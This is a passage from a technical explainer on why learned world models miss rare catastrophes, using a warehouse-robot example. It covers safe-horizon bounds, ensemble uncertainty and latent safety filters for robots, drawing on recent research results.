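Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also defines a version of exploitability with a tolerance, ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank a pair of policies in opposite orders and the policies' values differ by more than ε in both models.

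The paper then derives a safe horizon for rewards between 0 and 1. As before, δ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in one step:

**H(ε, δ) = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]**

If the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ, is at most H, no reversal can be larger than ε. When γ is 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps.

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's limit on how much one policy's value can differ between two models. In a reversal larger than ε, the two policies' differences must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one exceeds ε. If the limit is ε or less, such a reversal can't happen.

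A simpler but stricter condition is also sufficient:

**1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)**

Under this rule, doubling the horizon requires a model with a quarter of the error.

### Why 99.95 per cent accuracy does not help the robot

The robot's model assigns a probability of 1 to a normal arrival by the short route, but the true probability is 0.9995, so δ is 0.0005. If each trip counts as one step and the loss from a fall arrives on the next step, rewards run from −50,000 to 10, a range of 50,010. The model's mistaken preference for the short route is worth 2, or about 0.00004 on a scale from 0 to 1 (2 ÷ 50,010).

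With these values, 4ε/δ is 0.32 and the square root is about 1.149, so the safe horizon is (1.00004 + 1.149) ÷ 2, or about 1.07 steps. The simpler rule gives a limit of √0.08, or about 0.28, which no planner can meet because an effective horizon is always at least 1.

Even the horizon of 1.07 is safe only in the sense that the model ranks the routes correctly. It corresponds to a γ of about 0.07, so the robot gives the next step only 7 per cent of the weight of the present one. The short route's true value is then 10 − 25 × 0.07, or about 8.3, which is more than the long route's 8, so the robot would take the short route even with a perfect model. Once γ exceeds 0.08, an effective horizon of about 1.09, the long route is actually better and the faulty model ranks the routes wrongly.

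Longer horizons require extremely accurate models if the tolerance stays at 2.

| Effective horizon | Largest model error with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1.07 steps | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 steps | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10 steps | 1 in 2.25 million |
| 100 steps | about 1 in 250 million |

The model's 99.95 per cent accuracy doesn't help because accuracy counts every trip equally. The one trip in 2,000 that the model gets wrong carries a loss of 50,000, which lowers the short route's expected value by 25. In the model, the two routes' expected values differ by only 2.

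A model that puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 is 99.96 per cent accurate, which is hardly better, but it gives the short route a value of 10 − 5 = 5, so the robot chooses correctly. The robot also chooses correctly with a model that doubles the true risk, although that model is exactly as inaccurate as the one without falls. The robot needs only a risk estimate above the break-even point of 1 in 25,000, which it won't have if falls are too rare to appear in its training data.

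Prediction accuracy can also be a poor guide to planning success in practice. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a long navigation task. The version with the smallest one-step error solved 12 per cent of the problems, while the others solved 20 and 54 per cent. The versions also differed in how much history they received, which may explain part of the result.

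### Limits of the theory

The theorems cover only MDPs with finitely many states and actions, where the agent fully observes the current state. A real robot moves through continuous space and observes only part of it.

The safe horizon is also a worst-case result. Some pairs of models reach the limit, so no better general formula is possible, but most pairs may be far from it. In two examples with an effective horizon of 10, the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula's upper limits were 8.79 and 8.52. For the robot at the same horizon, the actual reversal is about 20 and the upper limit is about 2,240. A model that fails the test may therefore still be good enough for its task.

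The main theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will choose the worse policy or that the difference will matter. For example, two policies that take the short route on 30.1 and 30.2 per cent of trips could form such a pair.

The tolerance can also understate a serious mistake because it measures only the smaller of the two differences in value. The robot's error counts as a reversal of only 2 per trip, although taking the short route actually loses 23.

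## Why do learned models miss rare catastrophes?

A world model can fail to predict a warehouse robot's fall for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. More data helps if the only problem is that falls are rare in the training data, but not if the robot cannot sense the wet floor that causes them.

### Too few examples

The chance that a log of 1,000 trips by the short route contains no fall is 0.9995^1,000, or about 61 per cent. A model that learns only from the frequencies in such a log estimates the risk as zero. About 30 per cent of logs contain exactly one fall, which gives an estimate of 1 in 1,000, twice the true risk, and 9 per cent contain more. The estimate is correct on average across all possible logs, but a robot that learns from one log has a 61 per cent chance of choosing the short route.

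A clean log does put a ceiling on the risk. If the risk per trip is p, the chance of n trips without a fall is (1 − p)^n. The highest risk that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 0.05. For small risks it is close to:

**p = 3 ÷ n**

Under the statistical rule of three, if no falls occur in n trips, we can be 95% confident that the risk of a fall is below about 3/n per trip. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −2.996. A thousand trips without a fall therefore rule out only risks above about 1 in 333. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 2,000 takes about 6,000 trips without a fall, or about 9,500 trips in total if one fall occurs during the test.

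The rule assumes that trips are independent and that future trips resemble those in the log. If the dock is wet only in winter, 6,000 summer trips provide no evidence about winter.

One common fix is to add an imaginary fall and an imaginary safe trip to every record, so that no estimated risk is ever zero. After 1,000 trips by the short route without a fall, the estimated risk is then 1 in 1,002, and the expected loss of about 50 looks too large to accept. But 1,000 trips by the long route without a fall produce the same estimate. The fix makes both routes look riskier without showing which one is dangerous, so a robot that has to pick one will again pick the short route for its higher reward.

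Data become even scarcer when harm requires several conditions at once. If a fall needs a wet floor, a heavy load and a sharp turn, and each occurs independently on one trip in ten, only one trip in 1,000 has all three. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a "curse of rarity", in which dangerous events make up a rapidly shrinking share of the data as situations become more complex.

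A model can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about rare events. Wang, Fan and Huang (*Not All Errors Matter*, 2026) built a small grid world in which an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained one model on 12,000 random moves, which included few pickups. Its average squared error on whether the agent was carrying the key was 0.070, but the error at the moment of pickup was 0.67. After a pickup, the model predicted 0.19 for "carrying", and the door opened in its rollouts only when that value was above 0.5. The planner therefore found no way to reach the goal, and the agent never got there.

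A second model, trained on a mix of expert and random moves, had a slightly higher average error on the same variable, 0.080, because its test data included more pickups. Models trained on that mix reached the goal in about 75 per cent of attempts. A pickup is a rare event that the agent wants, but errors in predicting a rare fall would likewise have little effect on the average.

### Training losses that favour the common case

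A model can also miss a danger that appears in its training data. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, the average error of its predictions over all examples. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the mean outcome, and one that minimises absolute error learns the median. The robot's damage on the short route has a mean of 25 and a median of 0. A model trained on absolute error would therefore predict no damage, even if its data included many falls.

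A model that outputs probabilities can represent the fall, but training does little to make that probability accurate. Training usually minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the true risk of a fall is 1 in 2,000 and the model predicts 1 in 25,000, its average loss rises by only about 0.0008. Raising the predicted probability of a routine event that always happens from 99.90 to 99.98 per cent would lower the loss by about the same amount.

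Weather forecasting provides a large test of this effect. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with HRES, a physics-based model from the European weather centre. Each AI model gave a single forecast value, and developers typically train such models on squared or absolute error. The table shows how the models forecast record heat over land in 2022, one to ten days ahead.

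| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false | Forecast records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The AI models missed more records because they forecast fewer of them. Biegert and colleagues separated how informative the forecasts were from how well calibrated they were, and found that the four models were about equally informative. The AI models' forecasts reflected signs of extreme heat but stayed too close to normal.

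The choice of score also determined which model looked best. HRES generally won when the researchers scored only the occasions on which a record fell, because this excluded false alarms. It did worst at longer lead times under a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. Neither score suits an agent that assigns a loss of 50,000 to a miss and 2 to a false alarm.

Training a model to output a range of possible outcomes removes much of the problem. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI systems that produce many forecasts for each occasion. These systems beat the physics-based equivalent on record heat and cold at almost every lead time. Their advantage grew with more extreme heat records but shrank with more extreme wind records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking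 heat* (2026) likewise found that such models miss far fewer heat records than the physics-based system.

These results show that learned models can predict events more extreme than any in the local record. The results may not apply to the robot, partly because a record temperature in one place can be ordinary in another, so the weather models have probably seen similar conditions elsewhere. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* leaves open whether the models can do the same for tropical cyclones and extreme rainfall, where there may be too few cases to test. Sampled forecasts, like rollouts, can also miss rare events because the sample is too small. A set of 64 has only about a 3 per cent chance of including a one-in-2,000 event.

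*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the usual loss for video models weights every part of the image equally, so the background dominates the loss. In an image of 512 by 320 pixels, a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high takes up 0.6 per cent of the area.

Engineers can give important cases more weight, but the results depend on what they weight. Wang, Fan and Huang found that planning succeeded 75 per cent of the time without extra weighting and 79 per cent with extra weight on pickups and door openings, a difference within the margin of error. Success fell to 35 per cent when they gave extra weight to the task's main variables at every step.

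### Safe and unsafe situations that look the same

A world model predicts from its latent state, so two situations with the same latent state get the same forecast. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues call this state aliasing. It occurs when the sensors cannot distinguish the situations, when the model loses an earlier observation that would separate them, or when compression discards the difference.

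Suppose the dock floor is wet on one trip in 100, and the short route carries a one-in-2,000 risk of a fall when the floor is wet and no risk when it is dry. A model that doesn't distinguish wet floors from dry ones learns the average risk, 1 in 200,000. This is well below the break-even point of 1 in 25,000, so the robot takes the short route in all conditions. The forecast is correct on average, but on each wet trip the robot accepts an expected loss of 25 to gain 2.

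More trips would only make the average more precise. A harm predictor that works from the same latent state cannot separate wet trips from dry ones either. Ma and colleagues make this point about risk scores in general and conclude that safety has to influence what the model represents. Engineers can check whether the latent state has lost information about the hazard by trying to recover the hazard from it.

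A detail that is harmless to ignore in one task can mark the hazard in another. Wang, Fan and Huang compared two models, one with errors about a fixed colour marker and one with errors about an irrelevant flashing signal. In the original task neither detail mattered, and both models reached the goal 97 per cent of the time. In a second task, the colour showed which of two exits was the goal and which was a hazard. The model with colour errors then succeeded only 82 per cent of the time, and 35 of its 240 attempts ended in the hazard. The other model still succeeded 97 per cent of the time, although its total prediction error was slightly higher.

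### Harm that builds up beyond the horizon

A longer horizon lets the robot foresee a distant edge if the model stays accurate, but it helps less with harm that builds up over many individually acceptable steps.

Suppose each hard stop wears away 0.1 per cent of a robot's brake pads. Every forecast of a single trip correctly shows the brakes working at the end, but they fail after 1,000 hard stops. To account for this, the robot would have to simulate all 1,000 stops or count the wear from each stop as harm when it happens.

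Ma and colleagues give the example of a car that merges slightly aggressively, which may avoid a collision itself but set off a chain of sudden braking behind it. Repeated waiting can also block traffic or provoke other drivers into less predictable behaviour. They argue that an agent should keep records of near misses, including which of its assumptions failed, because looking further ahead is not enough. Their article proposes this design but does not test it.

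### Causes that the model leaves out

Some harms depend on variables that the model omits, and people's reactions to the agent are a common example. Suppose a warehouse robot learns from logs in which workers keep their distance. Once the workers notice that it always stops for them, they begin to step in front of it. A model that treats workers as moving obstacles with fixed habits will not predict that the robot's behaviour changes theirs.

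Logs can also mislead when people chose their actions using information that the model lacks. If human drivers sped through the dock passage only when they could see that it was empty, the log contains many fast trips and no collisions. A model that doesn't track whether the passage was empty will learn that speed is safe. Ma and colleagues warn that predicting what usually follows an action is not the same as knowing what would follow if the agent chose it. They add that better calibration cannot recover a hazard that the model cannot represent.

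The planner for the board game Diplomacy had this problem when its model received only the planner's own orders. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) instead uses a language model to predict what will happen after each possible driving action, and checks each action against every likely move by the other vehicle. On a simulated roundabout, it missed 7.5 per cent of dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 1.1 per cent of safe ones. A baseline that assumed constant velocity missed 29 per cent and raised false alarms on 13 per cent.

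The language model predicted the other vehicle's next action correctly only three times in four. It could still detect most dangers because it considered more than one possible action. But the other vehicle was also automated, so the test does not show how well the method would predict people's actions.

### Safe behaviour removes the evidence

If an operator always stops a robot just before it reaches an edge, the robot's log will contain no falls. A careful agent has the same effect on its own log. This is worse than simply having little data on dangerous situations, because the log contains such situations but nearly all of them end well. A model trained on it learns that dangerous situations tend to end safely without intervention, and more data of the same kind reinforces the mistake.

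*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* measured the effect on two existing driving models, Vista and GEM. The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents, gave each model one image from shortly before the collision along with the car's actual path, and had the model generate the rest of the video. Starting half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12. In most of the other videos, the car left its given path, the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing, or the scene froze. In some, the other vehicle vanished.

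A new model, trained on roughly equal amounts of routine driving and accident footage with extra weight on the parts of the image that contain other road users, generated the collision in 86 of the 100 scenes. It also generated false collisions in 8 per cent of safe clips from the accident collection, compared with 2 per cent for the older models. No model exceeded 1 per cent on routine driving data. Even a 1 per cent rate would make most alarms false on real roads, because collisions there are extremely rare.

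At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 7 metres in half a second, so a warning half a second before a crash would seldom prevent it. But the new model's forecasts also improved earlier decisions. The researchers drove a van towards a dummy pedestrian in six trials and used each model to choose between braking and continuing. After the dummy began to cross, the new model chose to brake every time, while Vista did so in 30 per cent of decisions. Before the crossing, Vista always chose correctly to continue, while the new model braked unnecessarily in 10 per cent of decisions.

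A shield can also corrupt the log. Suppose it replaces the robot's proposed short route with a longer one, but the log pairs the robot's proposal with the outcome. The world model then learns that the short route leads to a safe arrival. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the proposed action from the executed one. A model of the physical world has to learn from the executed action.

Learning about the danger directly is expensive. To estimate the risk of a fall to within about a third, the robot needs to fall roughly ten times, which takes about 20,000 trips and causes 500,000 in damage. Even if engineers then made the route perfectly safe, the robot would need 250,000 trips to earn that back at 2 per trip.

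If the robot stops using the route after its first fall, it never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate of the risk, so an unlucky robot could avoid a nearly safe route forever. A robot that underestimates the risk keeps using the route, but only an accident corrects its estimate. The main alternatives are to learn from other people's accidents, as the new driving model did, or to search for failures in simulation.

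### Why tail-risk measures need the rare event in the model

A limit on expected damage can fail to rule out a catastrophe even if the model predicts it correctly. Suppose the robot never falls on a third route but scrapes a wall on every trip, which does 25 units of damage. This route and the short one have the same expected damage, so any limit on expected damage either allows both or rules out both, although only the short route can destroy the robot.

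Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over a chosen share of the worst cases, distinguishes the two routes. The worst 1 per cent of 2,000 short trips is 20 trips, one of which has a fall, so the CVaR is 50,000 ÷ 20 = 2,500. The worst 0.1 per cent is two trips, so the CVaR is 50,000 ÷ 2 = 25,000. For the route with the scraped wall, the CVaR is 25 at both levels.

If the model gives a fall the probability q, and the worst share α is larger than q, the formula for the short route is:

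**CVaR = 50,000 × q ÷ α**

The table applies it to three models of the short route.

| Probability of a fall in the model | Expected cost | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 (correct) | 25 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 25,000 | 2 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the CVaR is zero at every level because it gives more weight to bad outcomes that the model already predicts but cannot add any that the model misses. Calculating the CVaR directly from a log has the same weakness. In 61 per cent of logs with 1,000 short trips, even the worst trip caused no loss, so the CVaR is zero however small a share of trips the designer includes.

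### Does competence require a good world model?

A highly capable agent might seem bound to know about the dangers around it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this claim. Their theorem concerns an agent that can achieve many different goals, each made up of as many as n stages, such as reaching one place and then another. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then reveal the probability P of any transition in its environment, with an error of at most:

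**√[ 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]**

The proof offers the agent a choice between two goals. For example, the robot could aim for at most k falls in n short trips, or for more than k, and its first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. By varying k and noting where the agent switches, an observer can work out how likely a fall is. The agent's policy must therefore contain this information, even if nobody built a world model into it.

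The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. The table gives the largest possible error for an optimal agent (δ = 0).

| Stages in a goal | Error for an event with probability 1 in 2 | Error for an event with probability 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.0045, or 9 times the true risk |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.0010, or twice the true risk |
| 4,000 | 0.011 | 0.0005, or equal to the true risk |

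For goals with fewer than about 4,000 stages, the bound cannot rule out that the agent treats a fall as impossible. A run of fewer than 1,386 short trips is more likely than not to contain no falls. When given the choices used in the proof for such a run, a robot that knows the true risk will therefore choose the same options as one that believes falls never happen.

An agent can also ignore rare events if it is allowed to fail occasionally. Suppose the goal is to make a number of deliveries in a row without a fall, and δ is 5 per cent. A robot that always takes the short route meets this standard for up to 102 deliveries, since 0.9995^102 is just over 0.95. Longer tasks and stricter standards therefore force an agent to account for rarer dangers, but only those that affect the goals it has mastered. Richens and colleagues note that a competent agent may not have to learn some low-probability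 transitions.

They also prove that an agent need not contain a world model if it is optimal only at goals it can achieve with its next action. In experiments, they recovered models from agents trained in a random environment with 20 states. The models' average error fell as the agents mastered longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. They did not report the error on rare transitions separately.

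*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. For agents that act partly at random, an extra term keeps the error bound above the robot's true risk until goals have more than 4,000 stages.

Both versions assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. If a fall destroys the robot, it can never return to its earlier states, so neither theorem applies. This excludes the irreversible catastrophes for which foresight matters most. Where the theorems apply, they show only that an observer could extract a world model from the agent's policy, not that the agent uses this model to check an action before taking it.

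## Can an agent tell when its model should not be trusted?

A robot whose world model was trained on data without any falls could still avoid the dock if it could tell that the model had too little data about that passage. Researchers call uncertainty from a lack of data or knowledge epistemic uncertainty. More data reduces it, unlike the uncertainty in the roll of a fair die.

### Comparing several models

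The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task separately. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, in which each member is a neural network that trains on its own random resample of the data and predicts the next state as a normal distribution. The width of that distribution represents randomness in the environment. Differences between the members' predictions represent epistemic uncertainty, because the networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and diverge where they have little.

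A planner can subtract a penalty for disagreement from the predicted reward:

**r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − β × u(s, a)**

Here r is the predicted reward, u is the disagreement between the models, and β sets how much reward the agent gives up to avoid one unit of disagreement.

Suppose the warehouse opens a new ramp that earns the robot 10 per trip. Five models predict that the robot will stay 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.6 metres from the ramp's edge, a standard deviation of 0.50 metres. On the familiar long route, which earns 8, their predicted positions have a standard deviation of only 0.01 metres.

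| β | Ramp, after penalty | Long route, after penalty | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.00 | ramp |
| 2 | 9.0 | 7.98 | ramp |
| 5 | 7.5 | 7.95 | long route |

The right β depends on how much harm a wrong prediction could cause, and a disagreement in metres gives no information about that.

A designer can also prevent the planner from using the model wherever disagreement exceeds a limit. Frauenknecht and colleagues point out that the possible loss from model exploitation depends on the largest model error in the region where the agent uses the model. They therefore restrict that region instead of shortening the horizon. Their method, Infoprop, stops a rollout when it enters a region of high disagreement or when the uncertainty accumulated along the rollout exceeds a second limit. A one-wheeled robot that learned to race this way outperformed a conventional controller after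 11 minutes of real driving.

### When every model makes the same mistake

An ensemble of models reveals a danger only if their predictions about it differ. If a log of short trips contains no fall, as is likely with 1,000 trips, every resample of it contains none. All five models then predict a safe arrival, and the penalty almost disappears. Adding more models would not help, because they would learn from the same log.

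In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) produced this kind of failure in a simulation. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a car among obstacles, then added a slippery zone that made the car go 50 per cent faster. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the warning threshold until the car crashed. Across a range of positions and headings, disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it. The positions were familiar from training, and only the car's movement had changed.

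Disagreement is also harder to interpret for models that work on latent states. Frauenknecht and colleagues note that such models behave differently from models of directly measured positions and speeds, and that researchers have studied their uncertainty much less. Robots that rely on cameras usually need latent states.

### Safety filters that learn from images

A shield built from an explicit model needs a written rule and a description of what can happen. Some harms are easy to recognise in an image but hard to write down, such as sweets spilling from an open bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a latent safety filter that replaces both the rule and the model with learned parts. The filter takes five steps.

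1. The researchers record camera images and actions, including failures. For a real robot arm, they made 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of lifts that spilled sweets.
2. A world model learns from these recordings.
3. People label the images that show a spill. From these labels, a classifier learns to give each latent state z a score ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure and positive otherwise.
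4. A critic uses rollouts in the world model to learn a safety value V(z). A negative value means that failure will follow whatever the arm does.
5. Before each action, the world model predicts the next latent state. If its safety value is above a small margin, which was 0.3 on the real arm, the arm carries out the action. Otherwise, a safety policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest safety value.

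The critic in step 4 learns from a recursion:

**V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }**

Here z′ is the next latent state after action a. During training, the researchers add a discount factor. The recursion then matches that of PROCO's critic, but with the signs reversed.

Suppose the arm has just jerked the bag upwards by its closed end. No sweets have fallen yet, so the classifier gives the state a score of 0.6, but every next action leads to a spill with a value of −1. The state's safety value is therefore min(0.6, −1) = −1. One step earlier, the score was 1, and the arm could jerk the bag, for a value of −1, or lower it, for a value of 0.8. That state has a value of 0.8 and is still safe, but the filter blocks the jerk.

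The researchers first checked the method on a simulated car for which they could compute the correct answer. The filter classified 97.6 per cent of states correctly from images, compared with 98.0 per cent for a version that received the car's exact position. In the next test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. As soon as the red blocks began to tip, the filter predicted that they would fall, 14 steps before the classifier detected a failure. The table shows the results of 50 attempts with each method. SQRL is the safety critic from *Learning to be Safe*, retrained here on the same world model.

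| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a red block over | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

For the real arm, the researchers trained a deliberately bad policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted a sealed bag by its closed end. When the bag was open, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts, often most of the bag's contents. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15 lifts, and only a single sweet in three of those. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 lifts both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The filter also stopped a human operator from pulling the bag up sharply but allowed a lift by the open end.

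Spilling sweets does little harm, so the researchers could use 150 spills for training, but 150 falls by the warehouse robot would do far too much damage.

### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

A latent safety filter inherits the errors of its world model. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the car's training data, the filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a crash. That error made the car more cautious than necessary. If the world model instead predicts a good outcome for a dangerous action, the filter intervenes too late.

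The same research group tried to prevent this with UNISafe, the 2025 filter that failed to detect the slippery zone. It adds an ensemble to the world model and counts a latent state as a failure if the ensemble's disagreement is above a calibrated threshold, so the safety policy avoids unfamiliar states as well as known failures.

UNISafe can also be too cautious. Cao and Bansal tested it on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they created a mismatch between the world model and the robot's observations, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the filters they compared, but it often left the task unfinished. It kept classifying states as unfamiliar and handing control to the safety policy until the arm stalled.

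An agent can reduce this cost by gradually extending the region it knows. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a system called Dyna-SAuR. It starts with some recorded data and a definition of failure, then repeats three steps:

1. An ensemble learns to predict the next state from all the data so far.
2. A filter trains inside the ensemble's predictions. It earns 1 for each step that is both safe and certain, and receives a large penalty if the rollout reaches a failure or a region of high uncertainty. A further term discourages it from blocking more actions than necessary.
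3. A task policy acts in the real environment while the filter moves each unsafe action to the nearest permitted one. The new data enlarges the region where the ensemble is certain, so the next filter can allow more.

In one simulated task, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the edge of its permitted range. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten training runs. On this task and on a simulated walking robot, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the three comparison methods. It earned at least as much reward as the two that account for safety, but less than the one that does not. The walking robot's reward stopped improving early, and Eisele and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet good at extending the region where its model is certain when a state has many dimensions.

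A familiar region can still be dangerous. After 1,000 trips on the short route without a fall, Dyna-SAuR would probably classify it as both certain and safe.

Whether an agent should avoid unfamiliar places depends on how often they are dangerous, which disagreement among an ensemble's models does not measure. Suppose an unfamiliar route earns 2 more than the long route but may carry the short route's expected loss of 25. The agent should avoid it if the chance of that loss is above 2 ÷ 25, or 8 per cent.

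### Correcting the filter after prediction errors

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures how wrong the world model has been. After each action, it infers the new latent state from the camera image and measures its distance from the state that the model predicted. It then sets a radius that would have covered a chosen share of the errors so far, such as 80 per cent. Before the next action, it searches all latent states within that radius of the new prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds.

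The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that sizes a margin of error from past errors without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. If α is the share of errors that may fall outside the radius, the filter updates it after every step:

**new α = α + η × (target − miss)**

A miss is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal used a target of 0.2 and an η of 0.05. If α is 0.2, a miss lowers it to 0.16, so the next radius covers 84 per cent of past errors. A step without a miss raises it from 0.2 to 0.21, so the next radius covers 79 per cent.

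In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. The researchers also tested a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed recorded throws in 480 runs across four filters and counted how many failures each filter prevented. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best filter. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but was fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

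The filter also has a formal guarantee that limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the simulated arm's settings and a run of 100 steps, the limit is 47 per cent of steps, with 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee does not limit the chance of harm, because a single large error can cause an accident. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts changing the robot's behaviour.

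Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive. The car had time to recover because it sped up several steps before it would have crashed. If the warehouse robot's first large prediction error is the fall itself, the correction comes too late. The filter also starts with its largest radius and usually shrinks it while predictions are accurate, so many uneventful trips could leave it at its least cautious just before the fall.

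### Preparing for the worst plausible outcome

A filter can take possible errors into account before any have occurred. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, add an adversary to the world model. The adversary is a network that changes each prediction to make the outcome as unsafe as possible, while the safety policy learns to cope with those changes. The recursion becomes:

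**V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of min over d of E[V(z′)] }**

Here d is the adversary's change to the prediction. Without limits, the adversary could make any action look disastrous, so Seo and Bajcsy impose two. The changed prediction must stay within a set distance of the original, and the resulting state must resemble the training data. They calibrate both limits on recordings the model did not train on.

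They tested the method, called LUCID, on a simulated car that random disturbances pushed off course. They knew the true set of unsafe states, so they could measure both kinds of error.

| Adversary | Safe states marked unsafe | Unsafe states marked safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 33.7% |
| Half the calibrated distance | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Calibrated distance | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Twice the calibrated distance | 73.3% | 0.7% |
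| Calibrated distance, but states need not resemble the training data | 75.9% | 0% |

Doubling the permitted distance caught almost all the remaining unsafe states, but the filter then marked nearly three-quarters of safe states as unsafe.

Excessive caution did not always make a robot safe. In another simulation, an arm had to slide one block onto another while the block's weight and friction varied. Without a filter, it succeeded in 44 per cent of attempts and failed in 54 per cent, compared with 73 and 19 per cent with LUCID. When the adversary could use imagined states unlike the training data, the arm never succeeded and still failed in 43 per cent of attempts. On a real arm that slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, LUCID reduced failures from 44 to 13 per cent.

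LUCID prepares the robot for variations that the training data contains, such as changes in friction. For the simulated car, Seo and Bajcsy calibrated each limit to cover 99 per cent of recordings. Falls that happen once in 2,000 trips could all be in the remaining 1 per cent. If the training data contains no falls, the rule against unfamiliar states may also stop the adversary from generating one.

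### How lost information makes a filter too cautious

State aliasing can also make a filter too cautious. If a safe situation and a dangerous one share a latent state, the filter has to treat them alike, so a filter that must catch nearly every danger will also block many safe actions.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this effect with what they call the overlap. They divide recorded actions into cells of similar actions taken in similar latent states. The overlap is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one dangerous action.

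| Cell | Safe actions | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 1 |
| C | 100 | 19 |

In this invented example, the overlap is 400 ÷ 1,000, or 40 per cent. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to block cells B and C to stop every dangerous action, which also blocks 40 per cent of the safe ones. If it allowed cell B, it would block only 10 per cent of safe actions but miss one in 20 dangerous actions. A filter that can make different decisions within a cell may do better, unless the latent states are identical.

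The researchers tested three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. The block was visible only in the camera images. The first filter used the planner's own latent state, and the second used a latent state from a world model also trained on safety labels. The third used a separate encoder (a network that compresses the images) trained only on safety labels. The target miss rate for all three was 2 per cent of dangerous actions.

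| | Planner's latent state | World model also trained on safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions blocked | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Dangers due to the block missed | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The planner's latent state retained almost no information about the block. When two scenes differed only in the block's position, the filter that used this latent state always made the same decision in both. The filter still missed fewer than 2 per cent of dangerous actions, because most dangerous actions involved walls.

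Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of goals, but 48 per cent of its runs ended in a collision. The separate encoder reduced collisions to about 7 per cent of runs without reducing the number of goals reached. These results suggest that a safety filter should have its own encoder, but they come from one maze and one world model, and the measured overlap depends on the size of the cells.

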